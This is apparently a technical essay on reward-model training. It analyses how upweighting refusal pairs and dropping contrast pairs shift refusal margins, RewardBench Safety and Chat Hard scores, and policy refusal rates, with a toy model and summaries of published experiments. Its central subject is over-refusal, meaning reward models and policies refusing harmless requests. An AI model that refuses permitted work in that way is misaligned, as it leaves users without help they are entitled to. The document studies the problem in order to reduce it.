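| Steps | Equal weights, h = 0.9 | Equal weights, h = 0.4 | Refusal doubled, h = 0.9 | Refusal doubled, h = 0.4 |
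|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.44 | −0.02 | 1.18 | 0.41 |
| 18 | 0.70 | −0.33 | 1.42 | −0.02 |

With equal weights, the model's ranking of the borderline prompt's contrast pair is badly wrong at first, and training on that pair lowers the refusal margin on every prompt, including the harmful one. Then *b* starts to grow, the two prompts' margins separate, and by step 10 the model ranks both pairs correctly. Doubling the refusal weight keeps the harmful prompt's margin much higher, but the model doesn't rank the contrast pair correctly until step 18.

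If training stopped at step 10, the upweighted model would be less accurate on the harmless prompt and no more accurate on the harmful one, which both versions get right throughout. If training ran to step 18, a benchmark would show no difference between the two versions. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting fades in this way, but reward models usually train for a single pass over the data, so stopping partway is the realistic case.

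Spillover can therefore be temporary, provided that the model can tell the two prompts apart. If some harmful and some harmless requests look equally dangerous to it, they share one value of h, and no choice of *a* and *b* ranks both correctly. Let the refusal pairs at that value have total weight w_r and the contrast pairs w_c. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = w_r / (w_r + w_c), where m is now the refusal margin, and this gives

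$$m = \ln\frac{w_r}{w_c}$$

Upweighting refusal pairs has its lasting effect on prompts that the reward model can't distinguish. On these prompts, doubling the refusal weight adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the refusal's score margin over compliance, and further training doesn't remove it. If the weights favoring refusal and compliance were 40 and 60, the margin would go from −0.41 to +0.29. The reward model would switch from preferring compliance on all these prompts to preferring refusal on all of them, so every gain in should-refuse accuracy on them comes with a loss of should-respond accuracy. Shrinking this group of prompts takes better contrast data or a more capable base model rather than different weights.

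The location of the contrast pairs also matters. With long training, the toy model's switch from complying to refusing settles halfway between the two kinds of training prompt. The switch comes at 0.65 with contrast pairs at h = 0.4, but at 0.45 with only cake recipes at h = 0, so in the second case the model refuses a harmless prompt at 0.5. This is consistent with *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, in which harmless prompts built from harmful ones worked better than generic ones.

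A team could also pick contrast pairs by how strongly the current model favours the refusal. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem in *Selective Tie Learning*. They add "ties", pairs of equally good answers, to stop preference training from relying on irrelevant features, and examine which ties help most. One of their rules selects ties by the size of the model's margin between the two answers, which would be zero for a perfect model. Their selection rules achieved about the same correction as random selection while using fewer ties.

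### What this means for filtering

We can also use the gradient factor to predict the effect of filtering pairs by difficulty. Suppose the reward model already ranks 3,600 of a team's 4,000 refusal pairs correctly by 2 points and ranks the other 400 wrongly by 2. The 400 hard pairs supply 45% of the initial training signal, and the team could keep that share with a tenth of the data by dropping all the easy pairs.

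But a pair can be hard because the request is subtly harmful or because somebody labelled it wrongly. If the refusal is marked as chosen for a harmless request, a good reward model will score it well below the rejected response, and training will then give the pair a factor of 0.88. Keeping only pairs that an existing reward model already ranks correctly removes most labelling errors, but the model being trained will learn little from the pairs that remain. Easy refusal pairs can still be useful. In the equal-weights run above, the refusal pair began easy, and its pull grew as the harmful margin fell, which stopped the margin from going below zero.

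Some losses require the chosen answer to win by a set amount, so easy pairs keep affecting training for longer. *APLOT* (2025) derives the slope of such a loss, which depends on how far the margin exceeds the required amount. If the requirement is 2, a pair with a margin of exactly 2 gets a factor of 0.5 instead of the 0.12 it would get without the requirement. Doubling a set of easy refusal pairs would therefore have a much stronger effect under such a loss.

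*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the update from a pair is the prediction-error factor above times a term that tends to grow with the distance between the two answers in the model's internal representation. Among pairs with similar prediction error, the more distant ones still had larger gradients. In the paper's data, safety pairs were far apart, since one answer refuses and the other complies. Reasoning pairs, in which the wrong answer may contain a single faulty step, were closest together.

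The toy reward behaves the same way. A unit step on the refusal pair raises that pair's margin by 1.81. A unit step on a chat pair whose better answer is 0.3 higher in quality changes only *c* and raises that pair's margin by 0.3², or 0.09. So if refusal pairs make up 5% of a mixture by count, they may well supply more than 5% of the training signal, and doubling them would change the model more than you would expect from their count.

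A team could instead let measured accuracy set the weights. In *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on several kinds of preference and regularly raised the sampling rate of any kind whose accuracy was below average. They also propose measuring conflict between kinds by training on all of them, continuing on one alone, and averaging the squared drops in accuracy on the others. Applied to refusal pairs and contrast pairs, both methods would respond only when a ranking flips, so neither would detect the fall from 2.00 to 0.25 in the table.

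### Why Chat Hard could go either way

In the toy reward, a refusal pair with two equally good answers changes only *a* and *b*. These cancel when neither answer is a refusal, so the pair doesn't affect chat comparisons. Any effect on Chat Hard must come from a change in *c* or from the smaller share of training left for other data.

The smaller share can only hurt, but probably not by much. When the team in the earlier example doubles its refusal pairs, the other pairs keep about 95% of their former share. A loss of several points on Chat Hard would be a lot to expect from that. (A much larger safety set would be another matter.)

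The effect through *c* could have either sign. Suppose the refusal is short and plain while the harmful answer is long, fluent and helpful in tone, so the refusal looks worse by 0.5 on quality. A unit step on this pair lowers *c* by 0.5, so the reward model rewards polish less. On a typical adversarial item in Chat Hard, the more polished answer misses the question. If that answer looks better by 0.6, the step improves the correct answer's margin by 0.3. The margin shrinks by the same amount on an ordinary comparison where the better answer looks better by 0.6. Since most Chat Hard items are adversarial, this kind of refusal data might raise the Chat Hard score while lowering the ordinary Chat score.

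Long, carefully formatted refusals paired with short harmful answers would do the reverse. Contrast pairs that favor a full answer over a one-line refusal would too, because they teach the model that longer is better.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, came across this link between length and refusals while trying to weaken a reward model's preference for long, formatted answers. They trained the model on about 74,500 of the Skywork preference pairs, estimated how each pair affected its losses on RM-Bench, and then reweighted the pairs. Accuracy rose from 30% to 66% on RM-Bench's hard chat items, where the worse answer has the advantage in style (much as in the adversarial part of Chat Hard). Accuracy fell from 96% to 52% on the easy should-respond items, where the helpful answer has that advantage over the refusal.

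Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 pairs that were in effect contrast pairs, in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer had at least twice as many words. The reweighting had cut their average weight to 0.27. About a quarter had negative weights, which the method handled by swapping the labels, so the model learned to prefer the refusal in those pairs. When the team reset all 2,112 pairs to their normal weight and retrained, the drop on easy should-respond items shrank from 44 points to 13, and the overall gain on hard items remained.

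This experiment shows that weakening a preference for length can improve performance on hard chat comparisons while hurting it on harmless requests, and that a small set of contrast pairs can prevent most of that loss. It didn't test upweighting refusals, because pairs with a refusal as the chosen answer kept almost exactly their average weight.

Large updates from refusal pairs might also lower the Chat Hard score by keeping the reward model from learning fine distinctions between chat answers. Xie and colleagues' results are indirect evidence against this. They divided each pair's loss by the distance between its two answers, which shrinks the updates from all distant pairs, not just refusals. Across two base models and two datasets, RewardBench's Reasoning score rose by about 5 points on average, while Chat Hard moved by less than 0.6 points in every case. If large updates were a major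 problem for Chat Hard, we would expect some gain there.

### From margins to refusal rates

A policy trained on these scores can respond to a given margin weakly or violently. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy in a few lines. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

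$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. This is the optimum described earlier, with β as 1/λ, so a refusal margin of m multiplies the odds of refusing by e^(m/β).

If a starting policy refuses a harmless request 2% of the time and β = 0.05, a refusal margin of +0.2 multiplies the odds of refusal by e⁴, or about 55, raising the refusal rate to about 53%. A margin of −0.2 divides the odds by the same factor, lowering the rate to about 0.04%. With a margin of zero, the rate stays at 2%, no matter how weak the penalty is.

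*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two answers end up equally likely when their reward gap equals β times the difference between their starting log probabilities. The rarer refusals are at the start, the larger the reward model's mistake must be before they become the more likely answer. Here, with β = 0.05 and a starting refusal rate of 2%, the required gap is 0.05 × ln 49, or 0.19. But the paper also describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a gap of 0.004 is enough to bring the refusal rate to 50%, and a gap of 0.01 raises it to 99.8%.

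By the same formula, doubling the refusal weight adds ln 2 to the margin on requests that the reward model can't tell apart. This multiplies the odds of refusing by 2^(1/β), which is 2²⁰, or about a million, when β = 0.05. No real training run would get that far, but a modest change in the mixture can have a large effect once a policy optimises hard against the resulting reward model.

Best-of-N sampling is gentler. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a closed form for its selection probabilities by placing the possible answers along a line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing score, each taking up a length equal to its probability. Drawing an answer then means picking a random point on the line, and best-of-N keeps the rightmost of N points. If a group of answers occupies the stretch from u to v, best-of-N returns one of them with probability vᴺ − uᴺ.

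If refusals always score highest, they occupy the reward quantiles from 0.98 to 1, and best-of-16 returns a refusal with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. The size of the reward margin doesn't affect this rate, and best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely as before. A reward model that is slightly wrong about a harmless request could therefore do limited harm in best-of-16 but a lot of harm in reinforcement learning with a small β.

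Compliant answers also differ in quality, and that can reverse the result. Suppose the refusal rate is still 2% and refusals score 0.2, but nine in ten compliant answers score 0 and the tenth, a really good one, scores 0.5. On a benchmark that compares a refusal with a typical compliant answer, the reward model would be wrong by 0.2. But with β = 0.05, the best possible policy refuses only 0.05% of the time, because nearly all the probability goes to the very good answers. In best-of-16, the refusal rate is about 6% instead of 28%. A ranking error on a benchmark may not affect a policy that can write something better than both of the benchmark's answers.

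Because accuracy ignores the size of the margin, two reward models with identical Safety scores can lead to very different refusal rates, and a reward model whose should-respond accuracy falls by several points may leave the policy's over-refusal unchanged. (The spread of scores across the policy's answers also affects how fast it learns, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show.)

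### Where the toy model breaks down

The formula for the refusal rate assumes perfect optimisation, but real training uses only the answers that the policy samples. If the policy samples eight answers to a prompt and refuses 2% of the time, about 85% of these batches contain no refusal. In those batches, the reward model's scores for refusals have no direct effect on the update, whether they are right or wrong. Rare refusals may persist, or fail to become more common, because they are rarely sampled.

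Training may also fail to reach the best possible policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when rewards mark each answer as valid or invalid, a weak penalty pushes a language model toward a few valid answers instead of the full range that the formula calls for. A model can easily learn to put almost all its probability on a single fixed text, and a stock refusal is among the easiest texts to repeat. If the reward model favours refusals even slightly, this collapse seems a real risk, though the paper doesn't test refusals.

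Partial refusals fit badly into a model where R is either 0 or 1. If we gave them R = 0.5, their score would lie halfway between those of a flat refusal and full compliance, and they could beat both only by being higher quality. But there's no reason to expect a real reward model to score them at the midpoint if it never saw such answers in training.

The prompts and answers in policy training may also differ a lot from a benchmark's, and Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead when they do. XSTest's safe prompts are short questions containing an alarming word. A nurse's long message about overdose thresholds, or a novelist's tenth request for help with a murder scene, could have a perceived harm far from that of any prompt in the test set, and the sign of the margin there is unknown.

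## Experiments that change the preference mixture

The clearest report of a trade-off concerns the Skywork-Reward mixture, which Liu and colleagues assembled from public datasets in 2024. The final version has 81,973 preference pairs. Nearly three quarters come from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets in which language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and about half of those pairs are mathematics. HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated chat answers, supplies 7,221 pairs. OffsetBias supplies 8,504 pairs in which the rejected answer looks good but contains a specific error. The remaining 6,709 pairs (8%) are safety data from WildGuardMix.

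WildGuardMix is a moderation dataset with about 87,000 training examples, which labels each prompt as harmful or benign and each response as a refusal or compliance. Most prompts come with several responses of each kind, so Liu and colleagues could turn the examples into preference pairs without new annotation. They made refusal pairs from the harmful prompts and contrast pairs from the benign ones.

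The team then cut this material down in two stages. First it trained an early reward model on the other datasets, with no WildGuardMix data at all, and tested it on the safety pairs. The model already ranked most of the ordinary ones correctly, so the team dropped them and kept only the adversarial ones, whose prompts come from a method for turning harmful and harmless requests into deliberately difficult scenarios. (An invented example would be a request for a phishing email dressed up as a scene in a play, and its harmless twin a real scene about a con artist.)

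In the second stage, the team added the whole adversarial subset and retrained. On an internal validation set, the model's general preference accuracy fell by more than its safety improved. The team then kept only the adversarial pairs that the previous version of the reward model had ranked correctly. Safety scores still improved, and the loss of general accuracy became negligible.

Liu and colleagues published no figures for any of this. We don't know how large the loss was, or whether it would have appeared on Chat Hard, since the internal set measured general preferences. They also didn't report the split between refusal pairs and contrast pairs, before or after filtering. If the filter removed more of one kind than the other, it changed the balance between refusing and complying as well as the difficulty of the data.

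The filter may have helped for at least three reasons. Some of the misranked pairs may have had wrong labels. Others may have been labeled correctly but been impossible for the model to tell apart from pairs with the opposite label, so training on them could only push its scores back and forth. Or the filter may have helped simply by leaving fewer safety pairs, which gave the rest of the data more influence on training. A control run with the same number of adversarial pairs drawn at random would have tested the third explanation, but the team doesn't report one.

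*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) describes a mixture of 30,000 examples for a newer kind of reward model that reasons in text. The safety data again comes from WildGuard and the trick answers from OffsetBias.

### Safety and Chat Hard also move when the safety data stay the same

Knowing how much scores vary for other reasons helps in judging whether refusal pairs caused a shift. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on the same preference pairs with eight different losses, and the results look much like the trade-off that people attribute to refusal data.

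| Loss | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 |
| Margin mean squared error | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with temperature | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 |
| Hinge | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 |
| Bradley–Terry | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| Focal | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 |
| Tempered log | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 |

Moving from Bradley–Terry to cross-entropy gains 2 points of Safety and loses about 4 points of Chat Hard, or 19 items. It also loses 21 points of ordinary Chat. The cross-entropy loss is

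$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\big[\log \sigma(r(x,y_c)) + \log(1-\sigma(r(x,y_r)))\big]$$

Cross-entropy pushes every chosen answer's score up and every rejected answer's score down, regardless of the other answer in the pair. That probably suits safety pairs, because detailed help with a harmful request is bad no matter what it is compared with. It suits chat pairs badly, because a decent answer may be the better one in one pair and the worse one in another. Cross-entropy then pulls the scores of such answers in both directions, while Bradley–Terry only requires the better answer in each pair to score higher.

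Margin mean squared error penalises any departure from a fixed margin *m*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{MSE} = \big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)^2$$

One loss trains the reward model to score a refusal and a bomb recipe exactly as far apart as two nearly equal chat answers. It raises Safety by 1.3 points and lowers Chat Hard by 2.4. Not every change to the loss produces this trade-off. The tempered log loss lowers Chat Hard by 4 points without raising Safety, and adding a temperature to Bradley–Terry raises both scores slightly.

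A second comparison removed some of the data but left the safety pairs unchanged. The maintainers of RewardBench told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie subset might overlap with the benchmark's prompts, so the team removed the affected pairs and retrained.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original data | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, overlap removed | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 |
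| Gemma 2 27B, original data | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, overlap removed | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 |

Safety rose in both models after test prompts were removed from the training data, although removing them should lower scores if it has any effect. Chat Hard rose by about 5 items in one model and fell by about 7 in the other. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs had preferences that differed from RewardBench's. The removal also raised the safety pairs' share of the mixture, but only from 8.2% to 8.7%, which seems far too little to explain a gain of 2 points. For the retrained models, a small validation set also determined when training stopped, so the data weren't the only difference.

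Some of these changes may be noise. Liu and colleagues give one score per setting, with no repeated runs. Wang and colleagues later trained Gemma 2 9B on the cleaned Skywork data with five random seeds. On RM-Bench comparisons with matched styles, the standard deviation across seeds was 2.6 points for should-respond accuracy, 1.6 for chat and 0.6 for should-refuse accuracy. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points for should-respond accuracy and 2.3 for chat. RewardBench uses different items, so its noise may differ, but a change of one or two points in a single retrained model is weak evidence of a real effect. It would be worth retraining with a few more seeds before acting on the invented team's 6-point drop on harmless requests.

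### Mixtures on which both scores rise

Differences are larger when the whole mixture changes. Liu and colleagues also trained their two base models on the RLHFlow project's mixture of about 700,000 pairs from eight public sources, and on an earlier version of their own mixture, which had 378,000 pairs.

| Mixture | Base model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, 700,000 pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 |
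| Skywork before selection, 378,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| Skywork final, 82,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 |
| RLHFlow, 700,000 pairs | Gemma 2 27B | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Skywork before selection, 378,000 | Gemma 2 27B | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 |
| Skywork final, 82,000 | Gemma 2 27B | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |

The RLHFlow mixture includes safety judgements from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but it gives lower Safety scores than either Skywork mixture, and its Chat Hard scores are about 20 points below those of the final Skywork mixture. The most likely reason for the Chat Hard gap is OffsetBias, whose polished but wrong answers closely resemble the adversarial items in that category. The RLHFlow mixture gives higher scores on ordinary Chat, as expected if training on OffsetBias makes the reward model give less credit for polish.

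The reduction from 378,000 pairs to 82,000 is more relevant here. Magpie made up about 93% of the larger mixture, so WildGuardMix can't have supplied more than a few per cent of it, compared with 8% of the final mixture. Although the safety data's share grew substantially, Chat Hard rose by 3 to 4 points and Safety hardly changed, which is the opposite of the expected trade-off. But the team also discarded more than four fifths of the Magpie pairs, keeping those with the highest scores, and better chat data could easily hide a small negative effect of the safety pairs.

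The most extreme preference mixture contains only safety data. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. The models scored 92.3 and 94.9 on RewardBench's Safety category and about 89 on Chat. The Chat score is well above chance, though below the roughly 95 scored by the much larger Skywork models. Apparently a reward model can learn most of what the easy chat comparisons require from safety pairs alone. Chat Hard would be a more demanding test, but the paper's baseline results cover only Safety and Chat.

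Malik and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of mixtures. For *RewardBench 2* they trained 120 reward models in one setup, varying the base model, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the mixture. One mixture was Skywork's. The other was the preference data for Tulu 3, an open language model, with about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had judged. The third option was both together. The table gives the Safety and Focus scores of the best model for each combination of base and mixture. (Focus is the successor to Chat Hard.)

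| Base model | Tulu data: Safety / Focus | Skywork data: Safety / Focus | Both: Safety / Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 81.1 / 71.3 | 88.0 / 93.7 | 89.8 / 88.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 81.3 / 72.3 | 90.4 / 89.3 | 86.0 / 85.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 81.8 / 72.5 | 89.3 / 86.3 | 86.4 / 84.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 78.4 / 76.0 | 83.6 / 83.4 | 79.8 / 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86.7 / 76.2 | 92.0 / 92.3 | 89.6 / 90.7 |

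(SFT, DPO and RL are successive stages in the training of Tulu 3: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.)

The Skywork data produced higher scores than the Tulu data on all five base models, by 5 to 9 points on Safety and 7 to 22 on Focus. Adding the Tulu data to the Skywork data reduced the share of WildGuardMix safety pairs from 8% of the mixture to about 2%. Focus then fell on every base model, and Safety fell on four of the five. The drop in Focus is the opposite of what would be expected if safety pairs were crowding out chat skills.

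With every base model, reward models trained on the Skywork data scored 8 to 13 points lower on factual accuracy than those trained on the Tulu data. A team that measured only Safety and Focus would have missed this trade-off.

The base model matters about as much as the data. With both mixtures combined, a reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B, before any training as an assistant, scored 82.7 on Safety and 83.2 on Focus. One built on the Instruct version scored 89.6 and 90.7. For Qwen 2.5, the Instruct version was 3 points worse on Safety than the raw model. Malik and colleagues also report that Safety drops as the Tulu base goes from SFT to DPO and RL, which they think suggests that the reward model inherits the strengths and weaknesses of its base. I would not rely much on this trend, because it occurs only with the combined data. With the Tulu data alone, Safety rises slightly over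 the same stages, and with the Skywork data alone, it rises and then loses part of the gain.

The two mixtures differ in size, topics, labelling and the models that wrote the answers, so we can't tell from the results what the refusal pairs contributed. Each score is also the best of several runs, and the team did most of its tuning on the Tulu SFT base, so that base had more chances of a high score. Because the right answer to every Safety item is a refusal, a model that had started to favour refusal everywhere would appear to have improved.

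Other results fill part of that last gap for the Skywork data. Across the five models that Wang and colleagues trained on it without reweighting, RM-Bench accuracy with matched styles averaged 98.6% on should-refuse items and 92.2% on should-respond items, so the models had not simply learned to prefer refusals. But when the refusal was longer or better formatted than the helpful answer, should-respond accuracy fell to 74.9%.

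### Correcting 572 refusal labels

No published experiment seems to vary only the share of refusal pairs in a reward model's preference mixture. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, changing the labels on a small number of refusals and retraining the model.

The training data are about 186,000 graded answers from real chatbot conversations, rather than preference pairs. Each grade is based on the user's next message and runs from 1 (the user rejects the answer outright) to 4 (the user is clearly satisfied). The reward model learns to predict the grade, and its score for a new answer is the expected grade.

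Users who ask for something dangerous tend to complain when the chatbot refuses, so the grading step marked many correct refusals as bad answers. Peng and colleagues had a language model search the low-graded answers for justified refusals. It found about 572, or 0.3% of the data, and corrected their grades.

In a second step, the team looked for approval that the grading had missed. If a user's neutral message was close in topic to a nearby message expressing satisfaction, the team also counted the answer between them as good, which added 12,310 positive examples. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without each step and tested it on RM-Bench with matched styles.

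| Training data | Should refuse | Should respond | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 39.7 | 95.5 | 77.0 |
| Refusal correction only | 68.3 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Extra positive examples only | 28.5 | 97.0 | 80.0 |
| Both steps | 90.4 | 72.0 | 79.3 |

With the extra positive examples, correcting the refusals raised should-refuse accuracy by 62 points and lowered should-respond accuracy by 25. Without them, it raised should-refuse accuracy by 29 points and lowered should-respond accuracy by 18. The Chat score changed by less than a point in both cases.

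This is the best direct evidence that rewarding refusals on harmful prompts also makes the reward model favor refusals on harmless ones. The effect on chat comparisons also matches the toy reward's prediction for refusals that teach the model nothing about quality. Peng and colleagues write that removing either step makes performance worse. That is true of should-refuse accuracy, but should-respond accuracy is higher without the correction. RM-Bench's Safety score, the average of the two, still rises from 63 to 81 when the correction is added to the extra examples, so the trade is very good by that measure.

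Changing 0.3% of the data can have this large an effect because the effect depends on the balance of grades among refusals of similar requests, and the other 99.7% may have little to do with that balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data held 800 refusals of sensitive requests, 100 with good grades and 700 with bad ones. Moving 572 from bad to good changes the ratio of good to bad grades from 1:7 to about 5:1. A team that knows refusal pairs make up 5% of its mixture therefore can't tell how large a change doubling them makes unless it also knows how many examples on similar prompts favour the other answer.

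The experiment is limited because it uses graded single answers and a small model, and the table shows one model per setting. The correction also fixed wrong labels, while a team that doubles its refusal pairs is usually adding to labels that were already right. A reward model that starts at 28% on harmful requests has far more room to improve than one that starts at 90%.

Wang and colleagues' attempt to weaken a length preference took weight away from contrast pairs, so it gives partial evidence on the effect of downweighting them. With matched styles, should-respond accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.4%, while should-refuse accuracy rose only from 98.6% to 99.4% and chat from 73.2% to 74.3%. The starting model was already nearly perfect on harmful requests, so the shift toward refusal improved accuracy there very little. The average on RewardBench 2 fell by just 1.4 points, so a team relying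 on it could easily have overlooked the drop in should-respond accuracy.

*RM-OPD* (2026) tests a rule that adjusts how much each domain contributes to the training of a reward model that writes out its judgements. With this rule, average accuracy rose by 2.5 points on safety and 3.4 on code, and did not change on mathematics. None of the twelve test sets covers chat. The safety gain was 6.2 points on RewardBench 2 but only 0.9 on the original RewardBench, where a third of the safety items reward compliance. Either a lean toward refusal or the greater room for improvement on RewardBench 2 could explain the difference.

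Two similarly controlled experiments varied the data used to train policies, without a reward model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) kept the number of refusal examples fixed while raising general data from 10% to 60% of the mixture, and over-refusal ranged from 5.4% to 21.2% without a steady trend. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) added harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones, which cut over-refusal near the boundary by 48 and 53 percentage points in two models, while correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points.

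### Which pairs count as safety data

Two safety datasets of the same size can have very different effects, depending on what each pair compares. PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the sources in the RLHFlow mixture, has more than 300,000 pairs of three types. In some, one answer is safe and the other unsafe. In others, both answers are safe or both are unsafe, and the label marks the safer one.

*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used this dataset to train a reward model that scores only safety. In early experiments, the model did worse on the paper's own test set when the training data included pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers. The researchers read these pairs and found that the two answers often hardly differed in safety, so the labels were close to noise. They kept only the 51,166 pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, about a sixth of the dataset. Similarly,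 when they built their own pairs, they used two answers only if GPT-3.5 had rated them at least 3 points apart on a 5-point scale.

The paper gives no figures for the damage, but results from Meta suggest that these comparisons are hard to learn. The safety reward model in *Llama 2* (2023) ranked 93% of safe–unsafe pairs correctly, but only 56% of pairs with two safe answers and 60% of pairs with two unsafe ones.

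Noisy pairs of this kind do more harm than you would expect from the small differences between their answers. A model that can't separate two answers gives them a margin near zero, where the gradient factor is 0.5. That is about four times the factor for a pair ranked correctly by 2 points. If the label is nearly random, those updates mostly push the model toward whatever irrelevant feature distinguishes the answers. A team that upweights "safety data" by repeating such a dataset may therefore lose accuracy on harmful requests as well as on chat.

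Shi and colleagues used the reward model's internal activity to find bad preference pairs. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features people can often interpret, they picked out 32 features related to safety. A pair scored higher if its chosen answer activated the safe features more strongly than the rejected answer did, and lower if it activated the unsafe features more strongly. Removing a small set of the lowest-scoring pairs and retraining raised the Safety score without lowering the Chat score.

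Filtering out low-scoring preference pairs looks like an easy way to remove labelling errors, but contrast pairs could be among the first removed. The rejected answer in a contrast pair is a refusal, so a feature that responds to refusals will count in that answer's favour and could lower the pair's score. RewardBench's Safety score might still rise, because it gives harmful requests about twice the weight of harmless ones. Anyone using this kind of filter should therefore check should-respond accuracy separately.

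NVIDIA designed its safety data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* to discourage refusals of harmless requests by using over-refusals as rejected answers. The prompts come from the same datasets that NVIDIA used for supervised safety training. A model generates the chosen answer by responding to the safe prompt, and a moderation classifier checks that the response is safe. Liu and colleagues also used contrast pairs, drawn from WildGuardMix, but kept only those that an earlier model had ranked correctly. NVIDIA describes no such filter on difficulty.

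One weakness is the use of templates for the refusals. If they share stock phrases that the chosen answers to harmful prompts lack, the reward model could learn to penalise those phrases and still overrate a more natural refusal of a harmless request. The moderation check tests only whether the chosen answer is safe, so a safe but poor answer could pass. NVIDIA reports no reward model trained without the over-refusal pairs, so their effect is unmeasured.

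## Experiments that train helpfulness and harmlessness separately

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed reward models to test directly what safety data adds. The training comparisons came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that keeps helpfulness and harmlessness separate. They started from six small language models: three sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and three of the newer SmolLM2 (135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters). They trained each type of reward model from each language model using the Bradley–Terry loss and three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models.

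The mixed model trains on all the helpful-only model's data plus the harmlessness comparisons, so comparing the two models in effect tests adding harmlessness data. The share of harmlessness comparisons rises from zero to about 27%, a much larger change than in the invented example, where the team went from 5% to 9.5%.

### What the two halves contain

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with language models and choose between two possible replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for advice or for help with a task and picked the better reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the *more* harmful reply, so the dataset marks the other reply as preferred. The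 team mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and its researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. The dataset contains about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

The less harmful of two replies is not always a refusal. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, manually sorted 4,200 of the preferred conversations in the harmless half. In 11.8%, the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, the reply was harmless only because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful but were preferred because the alternative was worse.

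At those rates, the harmless half adds roughly 5,000 pairs in which the chosen answer is a proper refusal or warning, and nearly 40,000 other pairs. In an invented but typical pair, the user asks how to get onto a neighbour's wifi, the chosen reply is "Sorry, I'm not sure what you mean", and the rejected one explains how. A reward model could learn from this to penalise help with breaking into networks, or to penalise help in general.

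### Adding harmlessness data to helpfulness data

Tanwar and Atanasova report accuracy on each RewardBench subset but not the category scores, which can be calculated by weighting the subset accuracies by subset size. The table shows averages over all six base models and their seeds.

| Safety subset | Items | Helpful-only | Mixed | Harmless-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals Dangerous | 100 | 0.2 | 41.6 | 95.8 |
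| Refusals Offensive | 100 | 18.7 | 87.0 | 99.0 |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | 11.5 | 86.1 | 98.7 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 88.7 |
| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | 91.4 | 63.9 | 5.8 |
| *Items right, of 740* | | 280 | 463 | 482 |
| *Safety score* | | 37.9 | 62.6 | 65.1 |

For the mixed model, the working is

$$\frac{100(0.416) + 100(0.870) + 154(0.861) + 136(0.312) + 250(0.639)}{740} = \frac{463}{740} = 0.626$$

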